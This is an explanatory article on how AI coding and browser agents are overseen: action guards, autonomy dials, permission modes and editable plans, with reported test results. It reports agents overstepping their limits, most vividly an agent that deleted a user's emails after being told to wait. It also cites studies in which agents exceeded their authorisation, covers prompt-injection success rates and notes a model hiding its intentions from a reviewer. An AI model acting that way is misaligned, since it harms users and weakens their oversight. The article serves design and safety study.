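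Later results look better. In tests that Anthropic published in August, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers, while the testers stopped 13.6%. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate on artificial attacks created by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison doesn't show that the reviewer caused the difference.

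OpenAI's figures are similar at first sight. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help, and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection. The prompt injection figure drops to 90.2% when deletion and data tampering are included, although the researchers say most of the extra misses weren't serious.

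The 0.9% of requests that Auto-review refused are all false alarms only if users were right to approve them. Users who click through prompts also approve dangerous actions, and a reviewer that copied their decisions would approve those actions too and still get a perfect score on this measure. The two products' miss rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents and OpenAI's 9.7% comes from cases its researchers wrote.

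### A test on 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of auto mode on requests that are easy to misread. Its 128 tasks involve cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. The wording ranges from an exact name ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") to a hint that some job "could use attention". For each task, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. Items it had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with a similar number, were often close by.

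The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were forbidden. Auto mode let through 115 of the forbidden changes (81%) and stopped 22 of the 111 permitted ones (20%). It missed some of the forbidden changes because it exempts one category from review, which included 93 of the 253 changes. But even among the 160 changes it reviewed, it let through 70% of the forbidden ones and stopped 32% of the permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any guard.

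The reviewer was stricter when the agent worked on live systems. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest that a guard could ask for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing. The user would then decide on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, so these rates shouldn't be read as estimates for everyday work. They attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks. They ran each request only once, in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Still, the test shows that a reviewer with a low error rate on ordinary work can be unreliable when the request leaves the limits unclear.

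The reviewer may not be to blame. A user might tell an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. A careful colleague would ask, but a reviewer that can only allow or block has to guess.

### Stating what the agent may do

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examined this explanation with the same 128 tasks. The team, which was not the one behind TaskVM, ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. In the original runs, the three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions they checked. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

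The researchers then added one statement to each request, specifying the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. In the file example, the statement limited the agent to files in the development environment that were owned by a user called alex and were part of the login component. The products' own reviewers judged the recorded actions again, with and without this statement.

| Coding agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
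|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, whereas changing a reviewer's strictness normally lowers one and raises the other. The drop in false alarms for Codex was small enough that it may be chance. Claude Code's 67% miss rate differs from the 54% in the original runs because its reviewer sometimes judged the same action differently. Across three rounds of judging the same 24 forbidden actions, it missed 10, 13 and 16.

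A stronger reviewer did not make up for unclear limits. With a more capable model from the same company, misses rose slightly for both Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a missing answer as a block. On another set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. But Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions. The results are compatible if OpenAI's test cases contained enough information to work out what the user wanted, since no model can reliably infer a rule that nobody has stated.

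Even when the limits were clear, the reviewer needed facts about the items involved. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Yang and colleagues ran a reconstructed reviewer with nine models. When given the limits, it still missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations. Adding tool results reduced the miss rate to 4%. This is a real drawback of Anthropic's choice to withhold tool results, although Anthropic found that adding them and the agent's messages made its reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. A possible compromise is to supply a few selected facts. For some commands that discard unsaved work, auto mode now tells the reviewer which changes are unsaved.

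Codex also had a problem combining its reviewer's two ratings, which are how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as low authorisation and medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible, which is not a good reason to approve something the user has just ruled out.

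The statements helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs contained a forbidden proposal. The share of tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. But Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key, so the statements were always correct and complete. A real user might not think of the colleague with the similar job number until it's too late, and nobody has tested what happens when a statement is incomplete or wrong.

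### Models trained to ask

An action guard is software outside the agent that runs whether or not the agent's model treats an action as risky. A developer can also train the model itself to stop and ask before doing something irreversible. The user may see a similar question in both cases, but a trained model asks only if it recognises the need. In Codex's Full Access mode, for example, the sandbox no longer blocks harmful commands, although Trębacz and colleagues note that the model is still trained to follow OpenAI's policy.

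Many products use both. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety report on its 2025 browser agent, lists three protections: refusing high-risk tasks, asking for confirmation before critical actions, and monitoring for threats. The report on GPT-5.6 has separate sections on accidental data destruction and on user confirmations while the model operates a computer. OpenAI also acknowledges there that the model took or attempted actions users had not asked for, though at low rates.

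A trained model can also ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" when it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour, because its earlier research had found this fault in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Training, like a guard, therefore has to balance asking too often against asking too rarely.

The agent's own model can draw on its reasons for the action and what it has found so far, and it can pose an open question. Its weakness is that a model that has misunderstood the task also decides whether to check. Trębacz and colleagues add that training an agent to finish tasks pushes it to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. They therefore gave the decision to a separate agent that only reviews.

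Test results with and without a guard give a rough idea of how much the guard and the model each help to prevent unintended behaviour. According to Tenten, a website for developers, OpenAI's internal test of computer use found unintended behaviour in 22.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% with the newer GPT-6 Astra. Adding the guard, Auto-review, reduced these figures to 4.3% and 1.8%. The newer model did better without the guard than the older one did with it. OpenAI's safety overview says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions.

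A test of prompt injection supports the same conclusion. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time without a guard and never in auto mode. Auto-review clearly helped, but auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison between the companies may be out of date.

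A guard is still useful with a better model, because a single mistake may still do serious damage and the guard is likely to fail on different cases than the model does. But an even smaller share of its alarms will be justified. If a new model takes a tenth as many dangerous actions and the guard stays the same, the share of justified alarms falls from one in six, as in the earlier example, to about one in fifty.

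### One action at a time, yes or no

Some harm is visible only across several actions. For example, a €40 purchase may be fine once but not twenty times in a day. An automated reviewer can take earlier actions into account to some extent. Auto mode treats a chain of commands as a single action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge what the program does. When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, auto mode checks the assignment at the start and the second agent's whole history at the end.

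Auto-review runs only when Codex asks to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other monitoring for that risk, such as checking the agent's reasoning.

Small miss rates also add up. If a guard misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, at least one of ten dangerous actions will get through about 84% of the time. Guards also can't catch omissions. If an agent forgets to send an invoice, the guard has no action to check, so the user has to notice the missing step in the plan or the result.

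A guard that can only approve or refuse an action also makes the agent guess what to do instead, as in the laptop charger example. Claude Code and Codex reduce this problem by giving the agent a reason for each refusal, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals. But the reason comes from the reviewer, which may also lack information about what the user wants.

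A guard could instead ask for the missing information. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Fairy, an agent for operating phone apps that separates the parts of a task that are clear enough to carry out from those that need the user's input. It pauses at an unclear part, asks about it and continues only once the answer has made the goal specific. On a benchmark of vague and complicated phone tasks, Fairy met 33.7% more of the users' requirements than the best competing agent. That figure is for the whole system, which also learns from earlier tasks, so the questions account for only part of the gain.

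The results on stated limits suggest that a good question could be valuable. By asking "Should I delete only your own files?" instead of "Delete this file?" each time, an agent could get a rule that it and the reviewer can apply to every deletion in the task. Yang and colleagues recommend asking such questions when the limits are uncertain, but they did not measure how many an agent would need to ask.

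## How autonomy dials work

A user who is repeatedly asked about deletions may prefer to answer once, in advance, by setting an autonomy dial. For each kind of action, the dial's position determines whether the action guard allows it, asks the user, sends it to an automated reviewer or refuses it.

### What changes when the user moves the dial

Moving the dial usually changes how the software responds to the model's proposed actions and leaves the agent's model and tools unchanged. Suppose Claude Code tries to delete an old folder inside the user's project. In Manual mode, the software asks the user. In "accept edits" mode the deletion goes ahead, in auto mode the automated reviewer decides, and in "don't ask" mode the software refuses.

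Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described six modes in September 2026, and all six were still available in late November.

| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands inside the project | The user gets a prompt |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the automated reviewer approves | No edits until the user approves a plan |
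| Auto | Whatever the automated reviewer allows | The reviewer blocks them, and prompts return after repeated blocks |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus actions the user approved in advance | The software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still lead to a prompt or a refusal |

The mode is only one of several checks, and Anthropic gives their order for developers who build their own agents on the same software. The software first looks for a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode. It then applies the mode. "Bypass permissions" approves every action that reaches this step, "accept edits" approves changes to files, and the other modes pass the action on. Next, the software looks for an allow rule, which approves a particular kind of action in advance. If no check has approved or blocked the action, the software asks the user, except in "don't ask" mode,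 where it refuses.

The six modes don't form a single scale from cautious to permissive. "Don't ask" and "bypass permissions" both produce very few prompts, so someone who only wants fewer interruptions could pick either. But "don't ask" refuses every action the user hasn't approved in advance, while "bypass permissions" lets nearly all such actions run.

Some actions are so destructive that the dial doesn't cover them. If Claude Code is about to delete the user's home folder, for example, it asks for approval in the terminal even in auto mode and "bypass permissions". It treats no answer within two minutes as a refusal, so an agent left alone overnight can carry on with other work. People who use "bypass permissions" can switch this prompt off with a setting whose name includes the words "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY".

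### Four settings and five roles

Yocco proposes a dial with four settings. When an airline cancels a flight, an agent set to "Observe & Suggest" only tells the user. On "Plan & Propose" it draws up a plan, such as booking another flight and warning the hotel, and does nothing until the user has reviewed it. On "Act with Confirmation" it prepares the booking and waits for the user's final yes or no. On "Act Autonomously" it books the flight and tells the user afterwards. Yocco reserves this setting for tasks the user has approved in advance, such as disputing charges under $50.

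Yocco recommends that new users start on a low setting and raise it as they gain confidence. Claude Code now starts new users in auto mode instead. Anthropic argues that many people approve prompts by reflex. If so, a low setting protects them less than it appears to.

Kevin Feng (who also led the work on Cocoa), David McDonald and Amy Zhang illustrate the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with a research project on the use of generative AI in the United States.

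| User's role | What the agent does in the example | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Asks for help, and approves any action the agent suggests |
| Collaborator | Reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the shared plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further | Comments and requests changes, but may not be able to take over |
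| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or wants to do something consequential | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

Consultants and approvers answer different kinds of questions from the agent. The agent might ask a consultant what the report should look like, but it would tell an approver that it is about to write a casual document with bullet points and ask for approval.

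These roles form a design scale for describing agents, whereas Yocco's dial lets a user change how an agent behaves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, separate from its ability. An agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unattended all day, and a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

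They also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it fails too many, they let a user answer requests for approval, then let the user give advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required score. An outside body could use such tests to issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would require a new assessment. By contrast, a user can switch Claude Code from Manual to auto mode immediately.

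A product's modes don't always match single levels on a design scale. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent chooses each action and the user only approves or rejects it, which makes the user an approver, at level four of five. But the user also has to answer more questions than in any other mode, which means low autonomy by the definition above. A single number can't show both that the agent takes the initiative and that the user is constantly involved.

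### What the dials inherited

Engineers ranked levels of automation long before AI agents existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the lowest level, the human makes every decision. At the fifth, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it tells the human what it will do and acts unless the human stops it. At the seventh, it acts and then tells the human. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human.

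Yocco's "Act with Confirmation" is close to the fifth level and "Act Autonomously" to the seventh. Neither Yocco's dial nor Claude Code's modes include the sixth level, where the action goes ahead unless someone objects. Claude Code does have a countdown, but the action does not happen if nobody responds. This is clearly the better choice for deleting a home folder, because the user may be out of the room.

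Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) that giving a whole system one level of automation was too crude. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. A system could then gather data automatically but leave a risky decision to a person. Most current dials keep part of this idea by letting an agent read more freely than it can change things. They rarely separate choosing an action from carrying it out, although Claude Code's plan mode does so by letting the user approve the approach before any edits.

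Research on adjustable autonomy added the idea that either the user or the system could change the level during the work. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe described software assistants that arranged meetings for their own research group. An early version acted alone if its user didn't answer in time, and once wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The researchers then had the assistants weigh the harm of waiting for an answer against the harm of a wrong decision. Today's products mostly use fixed rules instead, such as auto mode's return to manual prompts after three blocks in a row.

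### One setting for everything, or many

The simplest dial applies to everything the agent does in a session. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, described one in Codex with three main positions. "Ask for approval" keeps Codex in its sandbox and sends requests for more access to the user. "Auto-review" sends them to an automated reviewer, and "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the requests. In the desktop app, the user has to add either of the last two to the menu through the settings and then select it, which makes it harder to turn the dial up by accident.

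With a single setting, however, the user has to trust the agent equally with everything. ChatGPT lets people set permissions separately for each connected app, such as an email account or a calendar. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow all actions. The standard account-wide selector leaves out the last level, so users can't turn off permission requests for every app at once. That level may be available only for an individual app or connected account.

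One app can handle several tasks, though. If Yocco's email assistant schedules meetings and sends messages through the same account, a permission for that account applies equally to both tasks unless the product rates one as riskier. But permissions for apps and accounts are easier for software to enforce. Software can always identify which account the agent is using, but it may have to infer whether a message about lunch counts as scheduling.

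Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, combines a general mode with permissions for each website. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, users can choose "Always allow actions on this site", but the agent still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants another service access. Some actions, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails, are off limits in every mode.

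The narrowest settings are rules for single actions. In Claude Code, a programmer can work in auto mode but add a rule that always requires a prompt before `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared repository. Codex lets users allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands that begin with certain words. Such rules match the wording of a command, so a rule against one deletion command doesn't stop a program that deletes the same files in another way. Anthropic also warns that its agent can sometimes run commands in forms the rules don't match.

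### Who may turn the dial

In companies, administrators can also control the dial, either by choosing its starting position or by removing positions. If an administrator makes Manual the default in Claude Code, employees can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator also disables it. Administrators can also choose a default that gives the agent more autonomy. According to Anthropic, Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

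A dial setting can also come from someone else's files. Software projects often include a settings file, and Claude Code reads its starting mode from that file unless the mode is "auto" or "bypass permissions". Without this exception, a stranger could give the agent more freedom when someone downloaded and used their project.

The agent should be able to turn the dial down but not up. Claude Code's software turns it down by pausing auto mode after repeated blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Only the user can turn it up, and asking the agent in chat to change the mode doesn't work. The automated reviewer also blocks several workarounds, including typing into Claude Code's own interface and launching another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. Claude in Chrome can't change permission settings unless the user explicitly agrees.

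The user can also turn the dial up while thinking about something else. Since the summer of 2026, Claude Code's prompts for many commands have included the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it approves one command and changes how Claude Code handles all later ones. The option is convenient for users who are tired of prompts, but that is probably also when they are least inclined to think about the rest of the session.

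### One position, several choices

Codex's development illustrates the trouble with a single dial. Early versions had three positions: suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) explains that two independent settings later replaced them, one for what the agent can reach and the other for when it has to ask. OpenAI has since added a setting for whether the user or the automated reviewer answers.

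What an agent can access and whether it asks for more access are separate settings. An agent that never asks is fairly safe if it can only read files, but much less so if it can change anything on the computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three levels of access: reading only, editing within a chosen folder, and full access. When Codex needs more, it can ask the user, ask the reviewer, or never ask. That allows up to nine combinations, of which the menu offers three. The menu is much easier to use, but it hides some sensible choices. For example, someone who wants an unattended agent to explain a program without changing it needs read-only access and no questions, which the menu doesn't offer.

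A dial can change the agent's behavior as well as the guard. According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who switches to auto mode to avoid approving routine commands may therefore no longer be asked which of two folders they meant. Claude Code has a separate setting that makes the agent more independent but keeps the approval prompts, though few users would guess that the two are controlled separately.

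Scales for describing autonomy have the same weakness. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that most debates about autonomy fail to separate how far to trust one agent from how well a person can coordinate many. Someone who runs ten agents on small, closely checked tasks and someone who leaves one agent alone for a day could both call their work highly autonomous.

### Labels that mean different things

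"Auto" means different things in different programs. In Claude Code, auto mode lets the agent do anything the automated reviewer allows. In Open WebUI, a program for using language models from different companies, "auto" lets the agent only read and search without approval, and the user has to approve every file change and command. Someone who moves from Open WebUI to Claude Code and chooses "auto" again gives the agent much more freedom.

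The label "auto" can change meaning even within Open WebUI, which can also run other companies' agents. According to Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review*, "auto" becomes "accept edits" in Claude Code. Claude Code then changes files without asking, while Open WebUI's own agent asks first. Open WebUI also runs scheduled tasks in a mode called "full approval", in which no action needs approval, though a new user could easily think that every action does.

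Claude in Chrome had a similar problem in August 2026, when Anthropic was moving users from one side panel to another. In the old panel, "Manually approve" meant that the user approved a plan listing the websites the agent would visit, and the agent then worked on those sites with few further questions. This was closer to Yocco's "Plan & Propose". The new panel had no plan, and the agent asked before each action, which was closer to "Act with Confirmation". The label "Skip all approvals" is also not quite accurate, because a few actions require explicit permission in every mode, according to the guide.

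Labels are probably clearer when they describe what the agent may do than when they describe its character or how many questions it asks. OpenAI's documentation from July 2026 gave administrators the choices "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". The August wording mostly describes what is allowed, as in "Allow read actions", but users still have to interpret "low-risk". OpenAI gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but users can't see in advance how the software will rate every action.

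### Settings that outlast their reason

People set a dial for one task, and the setting often carries over to later ones. Claude in Chrome's newer side panel keeps the user's choice of mode for future sessions. Someone who chooses "Skip all approvals" to fill in a harmless form on Monday will still be in that mode when the agent works in their email on Thursday.

Old allow rules can make Manual mode less careful than auto mode for some commands. Many Claude Code users have written rules that let the agent run any Python command, which in practice lets it run any program. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. A user who switches to Manual to be more careful may then have Python commands run without any check because of a rule they wrote months ago. An interface could prevent this by showing the active rules whenever the mode changes.

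A setting can also change without the user doing anything. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, users who had chosen another mode kept it, but those who had relied on the old default, Manual, moved to auto. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens. OpenAI made a more abrupt change that month when it retired Codex's cautious "untrusted" setting. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports that Codex refused to start a session if the setting was still in the user's files. This is annoying, but it prevents users from assuming that the old protection is still in place.

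Yocco suggests that designers track how often users change the dial, and takes frequent changes as a sign of unstable trust. Infrequent changes don't necessarily show stable trust, because users who never touch the dial may be content with it or may have forgotten that it exists.

### Limits that exist only as instructions

Instead of changing a setting, a user can tell the agent what not to do. This is the easiest kind of limit to set but also the weakest because, unlike a deny rule, it works only if the agent's model retains the instruction and follows it.

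On 23 February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw began deleting emails against the instructions of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was much larger. Yue used a phone to tell the agent to stop, but it continued until Yue ran to the computer and ended it.

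The likely cause is the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a long session exceeds that limit, the software replaces older parts with a summary. The summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because Yue's question had just restated the rule.

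Claude Code has the same weakness. Its automated reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action, even if its ordinary rules would allow it. But the reviewer reads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear if the software drops that message when summarising the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. OpenClaw now documents enforced settings for running commands, from "deny" to "full". ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting would match Yue's instruction almost exactly, since the agent could read every email in an inbox but would have to ask before deleting one.

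*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers, at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 real cases from news reports, online forums and other sources, and used them to build 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. For each task, they defined in advance what counted as finishing it and which actions went beyond the request. For example, when the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, posting on the forum from the user's account goes beyond the request.

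The test environment did not block the unauthorised action, but the agent could always finish the task without it. A language model played the user and replied only if the agent wrote to it. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6% for the worst. It was about the same in runs that completed the task (19.1%), and barely changed between low and high reasoning effort (19.3% and 19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting item next to the relevant one, than when malicious text contained instructions to do so (23.5% against 17.6%).

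Several of these pressures correspond to problems with dials. A new instruction can conflict with a standing setting. An old instruction can still seem to apply after circumstances have changed. The agent can also take in so much material that it loses an early detail that set the limit, as apparently happened to Yue.

The researchers built the tasks around situations that had led agents astray before, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. It may also be too low for those situations, since they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance. The tasks deliberately didn't name the forbidden action or warn against it, so the agent had to work out that "consult the forum" doesn't include posting there. The study therefore shows how often agents misjudge implicit limits, not how often they ignore a rule as plain as Yue's. Clearly stated limits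 can work much better, as Yang and colleagues found when they added them to ambiguous requests.

Agents went too far in 14.0% of runs where they contacted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, but the runs with questions may also have differed in other ways. The simulated user always replied, never changed its mind and never tired of questions. The researchers say studies with real people are needed before treating the link as causal.

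## How the three controls differ and combine in one task

Editable plans, action guards and autonomy dials involve the user at different times, so they require different knowledge and stop different errors.

| | Editable plan | Action guard | Autonomy dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user decides | The course of the work | Whether one action may happen | Which kinds of action need approval |
| When | Before the work, and when the plan changes | Just before the action | In advance, often before the task exists |
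| How often | Once per task, plus once per revision | Once for every action the guard stops | Rarely, but the choice covers many tasks |
| What the user must understand | The goal, and whether these steps would reach it | What this action does, and whether anyone can undo it | Which kinds of action could do harm in cases still to come |
| Errors it can stop | A misunderstood goal, a poor method, a missing step | A harmful action that the guard recognises | Harm from any kind of action the user has restricted |
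| Errors it cannot stop | A wrong click or value within a step | An omission, or a mistake in an action that looks harmless | A mistake in any action the setting allows |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action. "Pay the invoice" may be the right step even if the agent then enters the wrong account number. A prompt before the payment could show the account number, but it might not reveal that the agent picked the wrong invoice.

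All three controls work better if the user can also stop the agent at any moment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats interruption and takeover as a separate form of oversight, because a situation can change faster than the user can correct the agent.

### One trip, 24 actions

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the airline in Yocco's example cancels the flight, and the user tells the agent to move the trip to "next Tuesday". The user means 7 October, but the agent plans for 30 September. (Yocco uses the same phrase as an example of a request that an agent should ask about.)

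The plan has five steps, which take 24 actions: eight to find a flight, seven to book it, five to move the hotel reservation, two to update the calendar and two to email the new itinerary to an assistant. Three actions are hard to undo: paying for the ticket (action 15), confirming the new hotel dates (action 20) and sending the email (action 24).

The wrong date is an error of intent, because the trip will be useless even if every action succeeds. In this example, the agent also makes an error of execution at action 17, when it clicks "Cancel reservation" instead of "Change dates" and the hotel has no other rooms. The table below assumes that the user reads everything carefully and that the guard stops every action that is hard to undo and no others.

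| Arrangement | Decisions if nothing goes wrong | When the user catches the wrong date | When the user catches the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval alone | 1 | Before the first action | Not at all |
| Approval of every action | 24 | When the agent enters the date | Before the click |
| Guard alone | 3 | Before the payment, at action 15 | Before the click |
| Plan and guard | 4 | Before the first action | Before the click |
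| Confirm-at-end | 1 | After the agent has paid | After the room is gone |

With a plan and a guard, the user catches both errors in time and makes four decisions instead of 24. The guard alone also prevents the damage, but the agent wastes 14 actions before the user sees the wrong date.

These results depend on what the interface displays. A plan that repeats the user's words, "book a flight for next Tuesday", hides the misunderstanding, so the plan has to give the date. A payment prompt that shows only a price also hides it.

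In a run without errors, the guard prompts the user three times. The wrong click is a fourth action that is hard to undo, so a good guard prompts the user a fourth time. But even a good guard does not stop some execution errors. If the agent selects a business-class fare instead of economy at action 10, the guard allows the click because the agent can still change the fare. The payment prompt is then the user's last chance to notice the mistake.

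The number of decisions also doesn't show how much thought each one takes. Judging a five-step plan takes longer than allowing a click, and users seem to treat the two differently. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of that gap must be because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Few products ask about every action, so 24 prompts is an extreme case. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried the agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, with its default approval settings. The agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, which the reviewer still found tiresome.

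### How the controls fit together

The plan narrows what the agent tries, although the agent may not follow it. The guard checks each action the agent tries and lets it run, asks the user or blocks it. The dial changes which actions run automatically and which require asking the user. In the trip example, the lowest setting might produce 24 questions, a middle setting three and the highest none, all with the same plan. The dial usually doesn't change which actions are blocked, so hard denials hold even if the user wants the action.

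Some dial positions, such as Auto-review in Codex, change only who reviews the actions that a guard stops. In the trip example, the guard would still stop three actions, but a model would review them instead of the user. The model could well detect that cancelling the hotel room contradicts the request, but it could not determine that the user meant 7 October unless an earlier message mentioned the date.

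Users can also combine a plan with a high dial setting and do without the guard's questions. GitHub suggests this for large tasks in the command-line version of its coding agent, Copilot. The user works out a plan with the agent, then switches to autopilot, in which, according to GitHub (2026), agents approve their own actions and retry after errors. With this combination, the user in the trip example would make one decision and catch the wrong date, but lose the hotel room. The combination suits programming better than travel because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code.

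### Which control wins

Two controls that cover the same action can conflict. A designer has to decide in advance whether approving a plan also approves its actions, whether a changed plan needs new approval, and whether any guards stay active at the highest autonomy level.

If the user has approved a plan that includes buying a ticket, the guard could let the purchase through or ask again. Asking again lets the user recheck the details, but some users complain about approving the same thing twice. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, an approved plan covers ordinary actions but not sensitive ones such as downloads, according to Anthropic.

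In Claude Code, a single keypress can both approve a plan and set the autonomy dial. Anthropic describes an approval screen where one option approves the plan and continues in auto mode, and another approves the plan but lets the user check each edit. Shift+Tab normally changes the permission mode, but on this screen it approves the plan, so a user who wants a stricter mode could start the work by accident.

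Jules, Google's coding agent, can even proceed without an answer. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user leaves the page, Jules approves its plan on a timer. This is close to the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, at which the computer acts unless the human objects. Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, so a bad plan may waste little more than time. In the trip example, however, automatic approval would let the agent buy a ticket for the wrong day.

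For plans that no person has to approve, Google has since added a second agent that criticises and improves each plan before Jules writes any code (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. Such a critic can find a step that won't work, but it is less help with a workable plan for the wrong goal.

Plans also change during the work. If the flight sells out while the agent is booking it, Magentic-UI and Plover would require the user to approve the revised plan. The older panel of Claude in Chrome also requires permission before the agent deviates from its plan or uses a website that the plan doesn't list. Software can check a website against a list, but it is harder to determine whether booking a different flight deviates from the plan, and this probably depends on the model's judgement.

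In Claude Code, approving a plan ends plan mode, and the permission mode the user chose then determines which actions need approval. If that mode allows the individual actions, the agent may not need new approval to change its approach. A designer could instead require approval only for important changes. For the trip, the agent could book a flight an hour later at the same price without asking, but would need the user's agreement to change the date, pay more or send the email to someone else.

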